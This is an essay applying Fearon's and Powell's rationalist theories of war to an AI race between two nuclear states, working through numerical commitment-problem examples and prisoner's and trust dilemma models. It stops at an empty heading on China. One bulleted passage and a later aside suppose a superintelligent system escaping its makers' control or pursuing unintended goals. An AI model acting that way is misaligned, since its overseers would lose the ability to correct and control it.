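# How an unneeded AI lead can give a rival reason for preventive attack

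## The argument and the ideas it rests on

A preventive attack is one a state launches because it expects another state to grow stronger and would rather fight now than bargain later from weakness. Thucydides wrote that Sparta voted for the war that began in 431 BC because it feared Athens' growing power. More recently, researchers in international relations and artificial intelligence (AI) policy have asked whether advanced AI could give states the same motive, since some people expect the first country with very capable AI to gain power over all others.

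The argument concerns a narrower case. Two nuclear-armed states could each build AI far more capable than people, and both would agree to stop short of it if each could check that the other had stopped. One of them, the leader, races ahead anyway. The other, the rival, can still try to break into the leader's data centres, threaten the leader or, in the extreme case, bomb it, but in perhaps two years none of that will work. The leader promises never to use its AI against the rival's survival, and may well mean it. The rival has to decide whether to rely on that promise and give up its chance to act. The lead has therefore given the rival a new reason to attack. It was unneeded in the sense that the rival would have accepted and kept a checkable agreement on mutual restraint. Most writers on the subject have the United States in mind as the leader and China as the rival.

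Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has no agreed definition. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, use the term for AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans, and they note that a few researchers think it has already arrived. Superintelligence means AI far beyond that level. Computing power, the amount of calculation a developer's chips can do, matters because developers have for years used more of it, together with more data, to build better systems. It depends on data centres, which a rival could strike, and on advanced chips, a large share of which come from Taiwan. AI now does much of the engineering behind new AI, so a small lead might widen by itself.

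Some people think that process ends in a decisive strategic advantage. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) define this as a state's ability to get the outcomes it wants by every means of power and to stay in that position indefinitely. They doubt that AI will deliver one. Other governments would fear what they call "trampling", the use of such an advantage to end another country's existence as an independent state.

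### Why rational states fight at all

War destroys lives and wealth, so both sides would do better to agree beforehand on whatever division of territory or influence the war would end in. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, took this as the central puzzle about war and illustrated it with two players who have $100 to split. If they agree on a split, each keeps their share. If they fight, each pays $20 and has an even chance of taking the whole $100. Fighting is worth $30 on average to each player (half of $100, less the $20), so both do better with any split that gives each of them more than $30.

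The splits that both sides prefer to war make up the bargaining range. In the example, the range is $40 wide, which equals the combined cost of the fight. Greater strength moves the range without closing it. A player with an 80 percent chance of winning would accept no less than $60, while the weaker player, for whom war is now worth nothing, would still rather keep a few dollars than fight. So saying that one state was stronger, or that it expected to gain, does not explain a war. Explaining a war requires identifying what stopped the two sides from finding a deal in the range or from keeping to it.

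Fearon sets aside leaders who are irrational and leaders who enjoy the gains of war while others suffer the harm. He thinks both matter in practice, but he is asking why war happens without them. He also assumes that the sides do not like gambling and that they can divide what they are fighting over. The last assumption may look doubtful for AI, since sole possession of superintelligence seems hard to share. Fearon's reply about such prizes in general is that states can usually add money or other concessions to even out a deal. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argues that because fighting harms both sides, there are agreements they both prefer to war even when nobody can divide the prize. They could draw lots for it, for example, but the loser may not keep to the agreement.

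That leaves two main reasons why bargaining fails between rational states, and one is private information. A state knows things about its own forces and willingness to fight that its opponent does not, and it has reason to bluff about them. If both players in the $100 game feel certain of winning, each values a fight at $80 and no split can satisfy both. Telling the truth often doesn't help, because the opponent takes it for another bluff or because it gives away a military advantage. Slantchev (2014), in *National Security Strategy*, gives the example of China in 1950. China might have kept American forces out of northern Korea by showing its troops to the United States, but this would also have exposed those troops to American air power. Instead, it secretly moved more than 300,000 soldiers and attacked. AI seems likely to make this kind of problem worse because, as Rendall and colleagues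 point out, nobody can count AI capabilities the way one counts planes or missiles.

The argument about AI leads depends mainly on the other reason, the commitment problem, which can arise even when both sides know everything about each other. Both sides prefer some deal to war, but they can see that one of them will later have reason to break it, and no world government exists to hold that side to its word. The standard cause is a shift in power. The rising state would promise to keep to today's terms after it has grown stronger, since the promise might spare it an attack while it is still weak. But as Slantchev explains, even a sincere promise may not be believable, because what the rising state does later will depend on the power it has then.

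In Fearon's account, a declining state can have a motive to attack even if it expects no one to attack it, because it fears the peace it will have to accept once its opponent can demand more. He interprets the 1991 war over Kuwait this way. Iraq was never going to invade the United States, but control of much of the Gulf's oil would have given it a great deal of leverage over a country that relied on oil. If this is right, a leader in AI does not remove its rival's motive by showing that it has no plans for war.

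The size and speed of the shift matter a great deal, because when power moves slowly, the two sides can revise their terms a little at a time, and no single revision is worth a war. Powell finds large, rapid shifts in power behind several kinds of conflict that scholars had treated separately. Powell also has a historical reason for wanting an explanation of war that does not depend on uncertainty about the other side. In the late 1930s Britain was unsure how much Hitler wanted. It became more certain after Germany occupied what remained of Czechoslovakia, and the more it learned, the less willing it was to accommodate him. A theory in which better information always leads to a settlement cannot easily explain this.

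### Prevention, preemption and the security dilemma

Preventive action, which includes sabotage and coercion as well as open war, aims to stop another state from becoming stronger later. Preemptive action is a response to an attack that a state believes is about to come, when striking first has some advantage. Slantchev treats the two as following the same logic but differing in timing. An attack on AI data centres while the leader is still developing its system would be preventive, and the rival would have months to weigh it. If the rival believed the leader was days away from using a finished system against the rival's nuclear forces, the same attack would be preemptive, and the rival would have very little time to find out whether it was wrong.

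Historians have found the preventive motive more often than the preemptive one. A. J. P. Taylor claimed that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war, which Slantchev thinks is somewhat exaggerated. Fearon argues more cautiously that Germany's fear of growing Russian power made its leaders more willing to take risks in 1914 but did not cause the war by itself.

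People also describe the AI race as a security dilemma, in which a state's efforts to make itself safer leave another state less safe, whether or not it intends this. The security dilemma overlaps with the commitment problem, and writers on AI sometimes treat the two as the same. In the usual accounts of the security dilemma, states distrust each other because they cannot see each other's motives, or because they know that motives change. In Fearon's account of preventive war, states understand each other's motives perfectly well, but they distrust each other because their situation will give one of them a reason to go back on the deal.

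The distinction affects what would reassure the rival. Good evidence that the present government has benign intentions should calm a rival that simply cannot tell whether the leader is benign, but it is worth much less if the rival thinks almost any government with that much power would use it. An AI race probably involves both worries. Patell and Guest describe a "type shift" problem, in which the leader's aims change because new officials take over or because dominance comes within reach. A rival could worry about this even if it believed everything the leader says about itself today.

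### The five premises

The argument that an unneeded AI lead gives a rival reason for preventive action rests on five premises:

1. Racing shifts power towards the leader.
2. The shift is large and fast compared with what it would cost the rival to act.
3. The leader cannot make a believable promise not to exploit its new power.
4. The rival has some option that might work, whether sabotage, coercion or force.
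5. Mutual restraint was available, and it would not have created the same danger.

If the first four hold, the rival has a reason to act before its window closes. They would also apply to a lead that the leader needed for its safety. The fifth makes the lead unneeded, which means the danger results from a choice the leader could have made differently. The conclusion is weaker than a prediction of war, because a state can have a reason to attack and better reasons not to.

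All five are open to dispute. Fearon himself, thirty years after setting out the theory, doubts that AI would shift power far enough. In the collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), he argues that a state able to retaliate with nuclear weapons stays safe from conquest however rich or inventive its opponent becomes. He gives the example of North Korea, which has a tiny economy. He also doubts that the change would be fast, because a brilliant weapon design still requires factories, training and thousands of small decisions. Others believe that a large enough lead in AI could undo nuclear deterrence.

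Part of this dispute is about whether the shift has to be real. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the same collection, stresses that stability depends on what leaders believe about the technology, and Patell and Guest likewise think a perceived threat could be enough to raise the risk of attack. That seems right about what might set off an attack, though attacking because of a false belief would still be a mistake. Leaders can also underestimate a threat. Rendall and colleagues expect many policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which would make them less likely to start a war over it.

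The premise about promises seems strongest when the rival is certain that the leader will gain overwhelming power. Patell and Guest agree that the leader would then struggle to make its restraint believable, though they think a combination of policy measures and technical breakthroughs might achieve this. They are more hopeful about a rival that is unsure whether a decisive advantage is possible, whether the leader is on course to get one, and whether the leader would want to dominate others. In that case, the leader would need to reassure the rival only enough to keep it from choosing war. How much this weakens the argument depends on how uncertain real governments are, which nobody has measured well.

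The rival might also be unable to do anything useful. Cyberattacks might not stop a national AI programme, and Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear-armed opponent over activity that looks harmless. They do not rule it out, citing the Cuban missile crisis, in which the United States risked nuclear war. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by Burdette and Demelash, sets out a framework of the conditions that push states towards preventive war and applies it to AGI. The later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, rates the probability of war as low in absolute terms, and an attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI as likelier than an attack to prevent one. The leader may therefore be the state most tempted to strike, which is a problem for an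 argument about the rival's temptation.

The premise about mutual restraint makes two claims, and people dispute both. Some deny that restraint is available. RAND's *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* models the race as a game in which each side does better by speeding up, whatever the other does, even though both would prefer that neither sped up. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, think traditional arms control suits AI badly because military and civilian systems are often the same and inspectors would need access to a country's military and economic secrets. By contrast, Rendall and colleagues see no clear sign that China is racing to superintelligence, which at least leaves room for an agreement. The essay *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* argues for mutual restraint, assurance and resilience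 in place of threats of preventive war.

Even a working agreement might only postpone the danger. One party could abandon it to gain a lead before the other could respond, a move known as breakout. Rendall and colleagues expect better algorithms to eventually let developers build superintelligence on widely available hardware, which would make breakout easier to attempt and harder to anticipate. A rival that feared breakout would again face a sudden shift in power and a promise it could not rely on.

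## The commitment problem worked through with numbers

The players in the $100 game divide the money once, but states keep dealing with each other, so a settlement between them has to survive later changes in power. Fearon models this by having two states divide the same prize in every period, indefinitely. The prize could be territory, trade or influence over other countries. In each period the rising state makes a demand, and the declining state either accepts it or goes to war. Whoever wins a war decides the division from then on.

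The example below applies this set-up to an AI leader and a rival. The numbers are round to keep the arithmetic easy, and they are not estimates about the United States or China.

### A deal that both sides want and cannot keep

The prize is worth 1 in each period. Both states value a prize one period away at 0.9 of what it would be worth now, a prize two periods away at 0.81, and so on (economists call the 0.9 a discount factor). Added up over all periods, the prize is worth 10. At the start, each state has an even chance of winning a war, and fighting one would cause each a one-time loss of 2.

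War is then worth 3 to each state (half of 10, minus 2). A steady 0.3 of the prize per period is also worth 3, so both states would rather accept any division that gives the rival between 0.3 and 0.7 than fight. Mutual restraint keeps the odds even, so this will still be true in every later period.

Now suppose the leader races, and the rival's chance of winning a war falls to 0.1 next period and stays there. War would then be worth −1 to the rival (a tenth of 10, minus 2), so it would rather give up the whole prize than fight. Both states know that the leader will then be able to take everything. The leader wants to avoid a war today, while the odds are still even, so it offers the rival all of today's prize, which is worth 1. The leader can promise more for later, but nothing will hold it to that promise. The rival expects 3 from war today and only 1 from accepting the offer, so it attacks.

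The leader could have prevented this war by promising the rival a modest share of the later prizes, if the rival could have believed the promise. Those prizes are together worth 9 today, so the rival would need two ninths of them, about 22 percent, to raise its total from 1 to 3. The leader would keep the rest, worth 7, compared with the 3 it gets from war, so it has good reason to make the promise today. But next period the rival would accept a share of zero, so the leader would have no reason to hand over the 22 percent.

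Fearon thinks Russia was in this position before 1914. Russian leaders who feared a preventive attack might have wanted to promise not to push so hard in the Balkans that they endangered Austria-Hungary, but he argues that such a promise was too obviously unenforceable to be worth proposing. Once Russia was stronger, Austria would have had to accept a more aggressive Russian policy, and Russia would have been drawn into one whatever its original aims.

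People who deal with each other repeatedly often keep their promises because they would lose future cooperation by breaking them. Slantchev notes that the threat to stop cooperating is much weaker when one side can hope to settle the dispute permanently by force. In the example, the rival has no credible threat left after the shift. Fearon points out that the rival has a commitment problem too. If it could bind itself now to fight next period unless it received a decent share, its bargaining power would not fall and it would not need to attack today. But fighting next period would be worth −1 to the rival, so the leader would not believe the threat.

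The war leaves the leader with 3, no better than the worst deal it could have had under mutual restraint. A leader that foresaw the attack would therefore have done better not to race. Fearon treats the shift in power as something that happens to the two states, so a shift that one of them chooses or hides needs a separate analysis.

### Paying the rival in advance

Part of the leader's difficulty is that it can hand over only 1 today, though it expects to have plenty to give later. Powell, in *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict*, likens this to a shortage of ready money. Anything that lets the rising side commit to giving more eases the problem, and he suggests access to capital markets and foreign aid as examples. In his version, the size of the prize also varies from period to period, and fighting is more likely when the current prize is small. If the leader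 in the example could irrevocably transfer assets worth 3 today, the rival would have no reason to attack.

The leader could also give up some of its new strength. Fearon observes that a rising state may benefit from transferring or limiting the sources of its power, and he interprets the old European practice of "compensation" this way. States that gained territory were expected to let others make matching gains, which reduced the incentive for preventive war. In the example, a leader that stopped gaining strength once the rival's chance of winning had fallen to 0.43 would avoid the war and end up with 7 instead of 3. Patell and Guest discuss more specific ways to make restraint believable.

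Transfers of this kind can create their own commitment problem, because they may give the recipient a source of military power. Fearon's example is the 1939 war between Finland and the Soviet Union. Stalin seems to have wanted some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland to defend Leningrad, and the Finns refused partly because they expected him to use the islands to press for more. Advanced chips might raise a similar worry if the leader offered them as compensation, though here the rising state would be the one making the concession.

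Fearon later showed that this worry causes war only if a concession produces a sudden jump in power. If small concessions produce only small changes, the two sides can keep adjusting. Powell adds that if war destroys a fixed fraction of the prize, the jump must be fairly large before war is certain. If war destroys a fifth of the prize, one side's chance of winning would have to rise by at least a quarter. He considers a jump that large less plausible than the small ones that rivers and mountain ranges might cause.

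### The conditions that Fearon and Powell derived

Fearon's own condition for preventive war is short. Write p₁ for the leader's chance of winning a war now, p₂ for its chance from the next period on, c for the rival's cost of war and δ for the discount factor. The rival attacks if

δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²

Fearon derives the condition by working back from the later periods. After the shift, the leader demands a share of p₂ + c(1 − δ), which leaves the rival with exactly what it would get from fighting at the new odds. The most the leader can give the rival now is the whole of today's prize. The rival adds this to the value of what it will get later and compares the total with the value of war at today's odds. In the example, the leader's chance of winning rises from 0.5 to 0.9, so the left side of the condition is 0.31, far above the 0.02 on the right, and the condition holds.

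Powell's general condition covers any two parties that divide a stream of benefits, cannot bind themselves about the future, and can each use force to secure some share at a cost. In terms of the example, it holds when

the rival's war value now + δ × the leader's war value next period > the total value of the prize

The leader will never accept less next period than it could get by fighting, so the most it can credibly promise the rival is what is left over. If that amount plus all of today's prize is worth less to the rival than going to war now, no deal can prevent the fight. Rearranging the terms gives Powell's preferred wording, that bargaining breaks down when the shift in power within one period is larger than the bargaining surplus, which is what the two sides would save by not fighting.

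The example does not meet this condition. War now is worth 3 to the rival and war next period would be worth 7 to the leader (nine tenths of 10, minus 2), so the total is 3 + 0.9 × 7 = 9.3, which is less than 10. The rival attacks anyway because Fearon's set-up gives all the bargaining power to the rising state, which makes every demand and leaves the rival with the least it would accept. In Powell's 2006 version of preventive war, the declining state makes the offers. His general condition is much harder to meet because it guarantees that bargaining breaks down no matter who makes the offers.

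How far to trust the example depends partly on how hard a bargain the leader would drive. After the shift, the leader would prefer any division that gives the rival between nothing and 0.3 of the prize to war. The rival needs about 0.22, or roughly three quarters of that range, and would not attack if it could count on getting it. An even split of the range would give it only 0.15 per period. War therefore requires the leader to drive a fairly hard bargain, though not as hard as Fearon assumes.

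With somewhat different numbers, even the leader's most generous believable offer would not prevent war. Powell's condition would hold if war cost each side less than about 1.6 instead of 2. It would also hold at a cost of 2 if the rival's chance of winning fell below about 2 percent, as it presumably would if the leader gained a decisive strategic advantage. Slantchev's textbook illustration also assumes that the rising side is as generous as it believably can be. It has two rounds of bargaining with no discounting, and the declining side's chance of winning falls from three quarters in the first round to one third in the second. War follows if the two sides' combined costs are less than a sixth of the benefit at stake in one round.

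*The Inefficient Use of Power* (Powell 2004) first stated the condition formally. One of the models that fit it describes domestic politics. The poor control the government during an economic crisis and want to prevent a coup by the rich. They offer low taxes, but they cannot cut taxes enough in a single period to satisfy the rich, and everyone expects them to raise taxes again once the crisis ends and the threat of a coup has passed. The rich therefore take power during the crisis. Power shifts in this model because economic conditions change, without anyone building weapons.

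The condition also covers preemption. If striking first improves a state's chances, a state that waits gives that advantage to its opponent, which amounts to a shift in power against itself. By Fearon's calculation, no peaceful division is stable if a state's chance of winning when it strikes first exceeds its chance when it is struck first by more than the combined cost of war, measured as a share of the prize. In the example the combined cost is 4 out of 10, so war would be unavoidable for this reason alone only if the gap were more than 40 percentage points, for example if a state had a better than 70 percent chance when attacking first and a worse than 30 percent chance when attacked. Fearon doubts that this often happens. He does not find European leaders reasoning that one side would want to attack whatever deal they reached, even in July 1914, when they held extreme views about the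 value of striking first. He thinks first-strike advantages mostly make other problems worse by narrowing the range of workable deals.

Powell also has doubts about the general mechanism. In the later chapter he writes that a shift larger than the whole bargaining surplus may seem suspiciously large, partly because a state that sees itself falling behind can spend more on arms to offset some of the shift. The rival in an AI race could likewise put more resources into AI. A fall from 0.5 to 0.1 in one period is an enormous change by historical standards, and far more than Fearon expects from AI.

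### How speed changes the result

In the example, a smaller one-time fall in the rival's chance of winning would still lead to war, as long as the fall exceeds a surprisingly low threshold. The table shows what happens if that chance drops from 0.5 to the level in the left column and then stays there. War now is worth 3 in every row.

| Rival's chance of winning from next period | Most the leader can believably give, valued today | Result |
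|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 3.70 | peace |
| 0.45 | 3.25 | peace |
| 0.42 | 2.98 | war |
| 0.30 | 1.90 | war |
| 0.10 | 1.00 | war |

The threshold is about 0.422, so a fall of only 8 percentage points is enough to give the rival a reason to attack. The threshold depends on how much of today's prize the leader can offer as compensation. With no shift, the rival would need 0.3 of today's prize to stay at peace, which leaves 0.7 to compensate it for a shift. Each percentage point the rival loses lowers the value of its later position by 0.1, or 0.09 when discounted to today. The leader can therefore compensate for a fall of at most about 7.8 points (0.7 divided by 0.09).

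A slower decline lets the leader compensate the rival gradually. Suppose the rival's chance of winning a war falls by 0.05 per period. To keep the peace, the leader has to give the rival 75 percent of the prize in the first period, then 70, 65, 60, 55 and 50 percent. By the seventh period, war is no longer worth anything to the rival, and the leader can take everything. The rival's shares have a discounted total of exactly 3, so it has no reason to attack at any point. It ends up with nothing and as weak as it would have been after a sudden shift, but it has been compensated along the way. A fall from 0.5 to 0.1 would lead to war if it took five equal steps and to peace if it took six.

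Gradual shifts can also cause war, depending on how heavily the states discount the future. With a discount factor of 0.99 instead of 0.9, the total value of the prize is 100, and today's share is a much smaller part of it. A steady fall of 0.05 per period in the rival's chance of winning would then cause war at once, because war would be worth 48 to the rival and the best believable offer only about 43.6. Krainin (2015) derives a condition under which fairly slow but persistent shifts cause preventive war, sometimes only after a delay.

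Meeting more often would not help the two governments much either. If they renegotiated every month instead of every year, the rival's position would decline less between meetings, but the leader would also have only a month's worth of the prize to give each time. The leader needs to spread the shift over more calendar time. If a period in the example is a year, the leader can compensate the rival for a fall of just under 8 percentage points a year. A leader that expected to go from parity to dominance in two years would far exceed that limit.

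### When war costs too much

In Fearon's version, raising the cost of war hardly makes war less likely until the cost reaches a limit. If war cost the rival nothing, any one-step fall below 0.44 would lead to an attack. If war cost it almost 4, the threshold would be 0.40. The cost matters so little because the rival bears it whether it attacks now or waits. If it waits, the leader will give it only as much as it could get by fighting later, net of the cost of war, so waiting only delays the loss by one period.

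The limit exists because nobody can take more than the whole prize. War now is worth 5 minus its cost, while accepting all of today's prize and nothing afterwards is worth 1. If war costs the rival more than 4, it does better to accept, however far its power will fall. Fearon's short formula omits this limit, so applied mechanically to the example, it predicts that the rival attacks even when war costs it 30, three times what the prize is worth. The formula gives sensible answers only when war after the shift would still be worth something to the rival.

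The destructiveness of war has a more gradual effect in Powell's version, in which war destroys a fraction of the prize and the declining state makes the offers. If the states care almost as much about the future as about the present, and war would destroy a fifth of the prize, the declining state attacks only if it expects the rising state's chance of winning to increase by more than 25 percentage points. If war would destroy half the prize, no increase is large enough to cause an attack. In both versions, the rival never attacks if war would be destructive enough, which is the main reason to doubt that the argument applies to states with nuclear weapons.

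That conclusion assumes the rival can lose nothing worse than the prize. The essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's theory to superintelligence and argues that more is at stake. Other countries can normally punish a state for breaking a treaty, such as by refusing to trade with it. The essay argues that, by definition, they could not meaningfully constrain a state with a decisive strategic advantage, so a rival that let the leader gain one would depend on the leader's goodwill to keep its sovereignty. The essay estimates a more than 50% chance that a country which develops superintelligence alone would then gain such an advantage.

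Fear for its survival can make the rival willing to bear much higher costs of war. Suppose the leader is certain to destroy the rival as a state next period, and the rival counts this as a loss of 10 on top of losing the prize. Waiting is now worth −8 to the rival, even if it gets all of today's prize. If the rival could lose a war today and still survive, it would attack at any cost below 13. If defeat today would also destroy it, it would attack at any cost below 8, which is still twice the earlier limit.

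But the same fear can also hold the rival back. If defeat today would still destroy the rival, but the cost of war is back at 2 and the rival is unsure what the leader would do with its advantage, the rival attacks only if it thinks the chance of being destroyed later is greater than one in three. If war would destroy the rival whoever won, as a full nuclear exchange might, no fear about its future survival could justify starting one. The survival exception therefore seems strongest for a rival that can act without starting an all-out war and is nearly sure what the leader intends.

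### What the calculation leaves out

The example treats each state as one decision-maker, and Powell shows how much can depend on this assumption. He describes a country with two political factions, where the one in power decides whether to go to war and how to divide resources at home. If winning a war would improve its chance of staying in power, the ruling faction may choose war even though the country as a whole would do better with a peaceful deal. This is more likely when the country can expect to win, when the losses from war would be small and when holding office is worth a lot. The problem is again a promise that nobody can enforce, since the other faction cannot bind itself to compensate the rulers for giving up the war. Even careful reassurance from the leading state might do little to remove this motive.

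The example also assumes that both states know the odds of winning, now and later. In reality, the rival would have to guess whether the leader's AI programme will succeed. Slantchev notes that this uncertainty can favour peace, because a state that may face either a serious decline or a mild one may prefer to wait. Suppose the rival thinks the race will either reduce its chance of winning to 0.1 or leave it at 0.5, and that it will find out which next period. If the leader hands over the whole of today's prize, the rival will wait as long as it puts the chance that the leader succeeds below about 26 percent. If the leader offers only half of today's prize, that threshold drops to about 7 percent. Doubt about the programme's success therefore helps to keep the peace, but perhaps not by much if the leader makes no concessions. The two sides could also disagree about the present odds, which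 would add a private information problem to the commitment problem.

The calculation includes only the leader and the rival. Outside states might help them avoid war by guaranteeing a deal or by adding to what the leader can give the rival up front. Outside states might also gain from a war that weakened both sides, which would give the leader and the rival another reason to avoid one. If a third country could build the same AI after the war, attacking the leader would be much less useful to the rival.

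The example also assumes that an attack settles the dispute for good. This is probably its least realistic assumption for AI, and Rendall and colleagues question whether a state could eliminate a rival's AI programme. If the only available attack reduced the rival's payoff by 2 and merely postponed the shift, it would be worthwhile only if the delay lasted at least three periods, even if the rival enjoyed the whole prize in each of them. Sabotage that reduced the rival's payoff only slightly could be worthwhile with a much shorter delay.

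Finally, the example leaves out the cost of staying armed. Powell points out that many models of war do the same, and that a state may prefer to fight if it would otherwise have to pay for deterrence forever. President Eisenhower raised this possibility in a 1953 letter to his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles. He worried that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely could drive the United States to war or to some form of dictatorship. In the example, a war costs the two states 4 between them. If each had to spend more than 0.2 of the prize per period to keep up with the other, and a war would end that expense, staying at peace would cost them more than fighting. No division of the prize would then leave both better off than war, even if neither side ever pulled ahead.

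## When a lead is unneeded, and what pursuing it tells the rival

The arithmetic above applies whether or not the leader had a safe alternative to racing. Stated exactly, a lead is unneeded if, when the leader chose to race:

1. the rival would have accepted an agreement on mutual restraint;
2. the rival would have kept to it for as long as breaking it could have endangered the leader; and
3. both sides could have checked compliance well enough to make the leader at least as safe under the agreement as in the race.

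Checks on an agreement not to build superintelligence can be good enough even if they might miss some cheating. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) describes an American government that sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of superintelligence if it builds it. If it holds back, it sees a 20 percent chance that China will build it, with equally bad results. A government that cares most about survival would race. With those odds, an agreement that cut the 20 percent to below 10 would make holding back the safer choice. If racing also carried a 5 percent chance of provoking a war, the agreement would only need to cut the 20 percent to below about 15.

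Nobody can observe what a rival would have done, so the leader has to guess. Suppose it estimates an 80 percent chance that the rival would accept an agreement, an 80 percent chance that the rival would then keep it, and an 80 percent chance that the checks would work. The chance of all three is only about 51 percent. A leader can therefore reasonably pursue a lead it doesn't need.

### Hard cases

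A rival that is behind has a reason to accept limits, because they stop the leader from pulling further ahead. Expansionist and security-seeking rivals both have this reason, so the leader learns little from acceptance about which kind it faces. Suppose the leader thinks the two kinds are equally likely, and expects a security-seeking rival to accept 95 percent of the time and an expansionist one 85 percent. Acceptance then raises the leader's estimate that the rival is security-seeking from 50 to about 53 percent. The leader would learn more if the rival agreed to intrusive inspections. If 80 percent of security-seeking rivals would let inspectors in and only 30 percent of expansionist ones would, the estimate would rise from 50 to about 73 percent.

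The definition does not require the rival to have good motives. The lead was unneeded if inspectors could have caught any cheating in time, even if the rival accepted only out of weakness. But if the rival would have broken out at the first opportunity and the leader could not have responded in time, the leader needed its lead.

Some rivals would refuse a freeze that left them behind but accept one at parity. A lead over such a rival is unneeded only if the leader could have safely let it catch up, which requires a way to confirm that the rival would stop at parity. Even then, giving up its advantage would be a sacrifice for the leader. This problem did not arise in the numerical example because the two states started level, but it probably would between the United States and China. DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* describes continuing strict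 American controls on high-end AI chips, alongside looser controls on some others. Beijing might see a freeze that kept those controls in place as a commitment to stay behind.

A rival's present government might also keep an agreement that its successors would drop. Patell and Guest worry about such changes in the leader, but they can happen on either side. The agreement would still be worth having if the leader could restart its programme about as fast as the rival could, because both would then be roughly where they had been if it collapsed. It would be worth much less if the rival could prepare in secret and get a head start. A leader might therefore need a lead over China in 2035 even if it didn't need one in 2027. China has the same difficulty with the United States, which elects a president every four years.

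Companies chasing profit can produce a national lead that no official decided to pursue. The lead is still unneeded if the government could have restrained its companies and the rival would have done the same. But the rival can infer less about the government's ambitions from such a lead than from its turning down an agreement. Rendall and colleagues take the repeated loosening of American limits on chip sales to China as a sign that Washington has not consistently tried to win a race. The rival may still not be much reassured, because the shift in power is just as large whoever caused it, and a later government could take over what the companies built.

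### Prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma

Whether the states could have held back depends on how each ranks the possible outcomes. Writers on AI mostly use one of two games, in which two states each choose to race or hold back, and both would rather both hold back than both race. In a prisoner's dilemma, a state that was sure the other would hold back would still race, because racing alone is its best outcome. In a trust dilemma, also known as a stag hunt, it would hold back too, and would race only if it feared that the other was racing.

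Katzke and Futerman argue that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma. They do not try to show that superintelligence is near or that it would be decisive. Instead, they accept the usual case for racing, which assumes that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that states know this and care most about survival. On those assumptions, they argue, a race is dangerous in three ways:

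- A rival that expects to lose its nuclear deterrent has reason to attack before the project is finished.
- The leader might lose control of a system that can defeat a superpower's armed forces. The system would also have to improve very quickly to give a decisive advantage, which would leave its makers little time to learn how to control it.
- The few people in charge of the system would gain enormous power over their own country, and could more easily carry out a coup.

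A state that takes these dangers seriously would prefer that nobody build superintelligence, so it would hold back if it trusted the other side to do the same. How much trust it needs depends on the payoffs. In Katzke and Futerman's illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back, 1 if both race, 2 if it races alone and 0 if it holds back alone. (Their table describes this game only if the second state's payoff comes first in each pair, the reverse of the usual order.) Here, a state should hold back if it sees more than a one in nine chance that the other will. The research agenda *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* gives a version of the game with 3 in place of the 10, in which a state would need to see a better than even chance. Katzke and Futerman think mutual restraint is much better than a mutual race, and they conclude that checks on whether the other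 side is holding back could be far from perfect and still work.

That conclusion depends heavily on the payoff of 0 for holding back alone, which is only slightly worse than the payoff for a mutual race. Yet Katzke and Futerman also describe being at an adversary's mercy as a worst case. If holding back alone were worth −50 and nothing else changed, a state would need to be about 86 percent sure of the other before it held back. They could answer that a mutual race is nearly as bad, since it might end in war or an uncontrolled system. They may be right, but a decisive advantage makes both racing and misplaced trust more dangerous, and it is not obvious which effect is larger.

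RAND's prisoner's dilemma report, despite its title, allows for both games. In its model, exactly one of two countries will develop AGI. The first to do so gets a payoff of A, and the other gets B. If they make the same choice, each has an even chance of being first, while a country that holds back alone has a smaller chance, x. If either accelerates, both pay a cost c, which covers dangers such as misuse, loss of control and conflict between great powers. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if

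(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

The left side is what a country gains on average by accelerating while the other holds back, before counting the danger. If this gain is smaller than c, RAND calls the situation a coordination game, which here has the same structure as a trust dilemma. Suppose being first is worth 100, being second is worth 20, and a country that holds back alone has a one in five chance of being first. The gain from accelerating is then 24. The table shows one country's average payoff for two levels of danger.

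| What happens | Danger costs 10 | Danger costs 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 60 | 60 |
| It races alone | 74 | 54 |
| Both race | 50 | 30 |
| It holds back alone | 26 | 6 |
| Type of game | prisoner's dilemma | trust dilemma |

Much of the disagreement is about how large the dangers are compared with the rewards, and a possible preventive attack is one of those dangers. A leader that put the other dangers at 10 and added 15 for the chance of provoking an attack would no longer want to race against a rival that held back.

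Whichever level of danger applies, a country that expects the other to race does better by racing too, partly because RAND assumes that two countries racing create no more danger than one. If the second racer added more than 24 to the danger, a country would do better to hold back even while the other raced. RAND lists extra danger from a second racer among the changes that could alter the game.

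RAND also models a race with many rounds, in any of which AGI might arrive. Until it does, the countries earn something from less advanced AI. If the harm from the danger is set at 10 and each country sticks to one policy throughout, mutual restraint lasts only if holding back earns a country more per round than racing alone would. The difference must be at least about 1.6 if AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving in each round, and 14 if the chance is 50 percent. Restraint therefore gets harder to sustain as AGI seems closer. It may be hard from the start, since companies with more capable systems can presumably sell more. Restraint is more likely to last if countries can detect cheating and respond by ending their own restraint.

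Root (2026) is more pessimistic in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*. Root starts with a one-round prisoner's dilemma in which cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but the two states sabotage each other. Adding "wonder weapons", repeated rounds or preemptive strikes makes the rivalry worse. The harm from repetition is a little surprising, since repetition can help in RAND's model. Root finds that cooperation may become possible once the model includes risks that build up over time and threaten everyone, such as misuse and misalignment (AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend).

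A security-seeking state has the preferences of a player in a trust dilemma, while an expansionist state has those of a player in a prisoner's dilemma and would exploit the other side's restraint. A lead is unneeded only if the rival is security-seeking, or if it is expansionist but inspections could have made it keep an agreement. But governments know their own preferences much better than each other's, so two security-seeking states can end up racing because each believes the other would exploit its restraint.

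### Would China accept limits?

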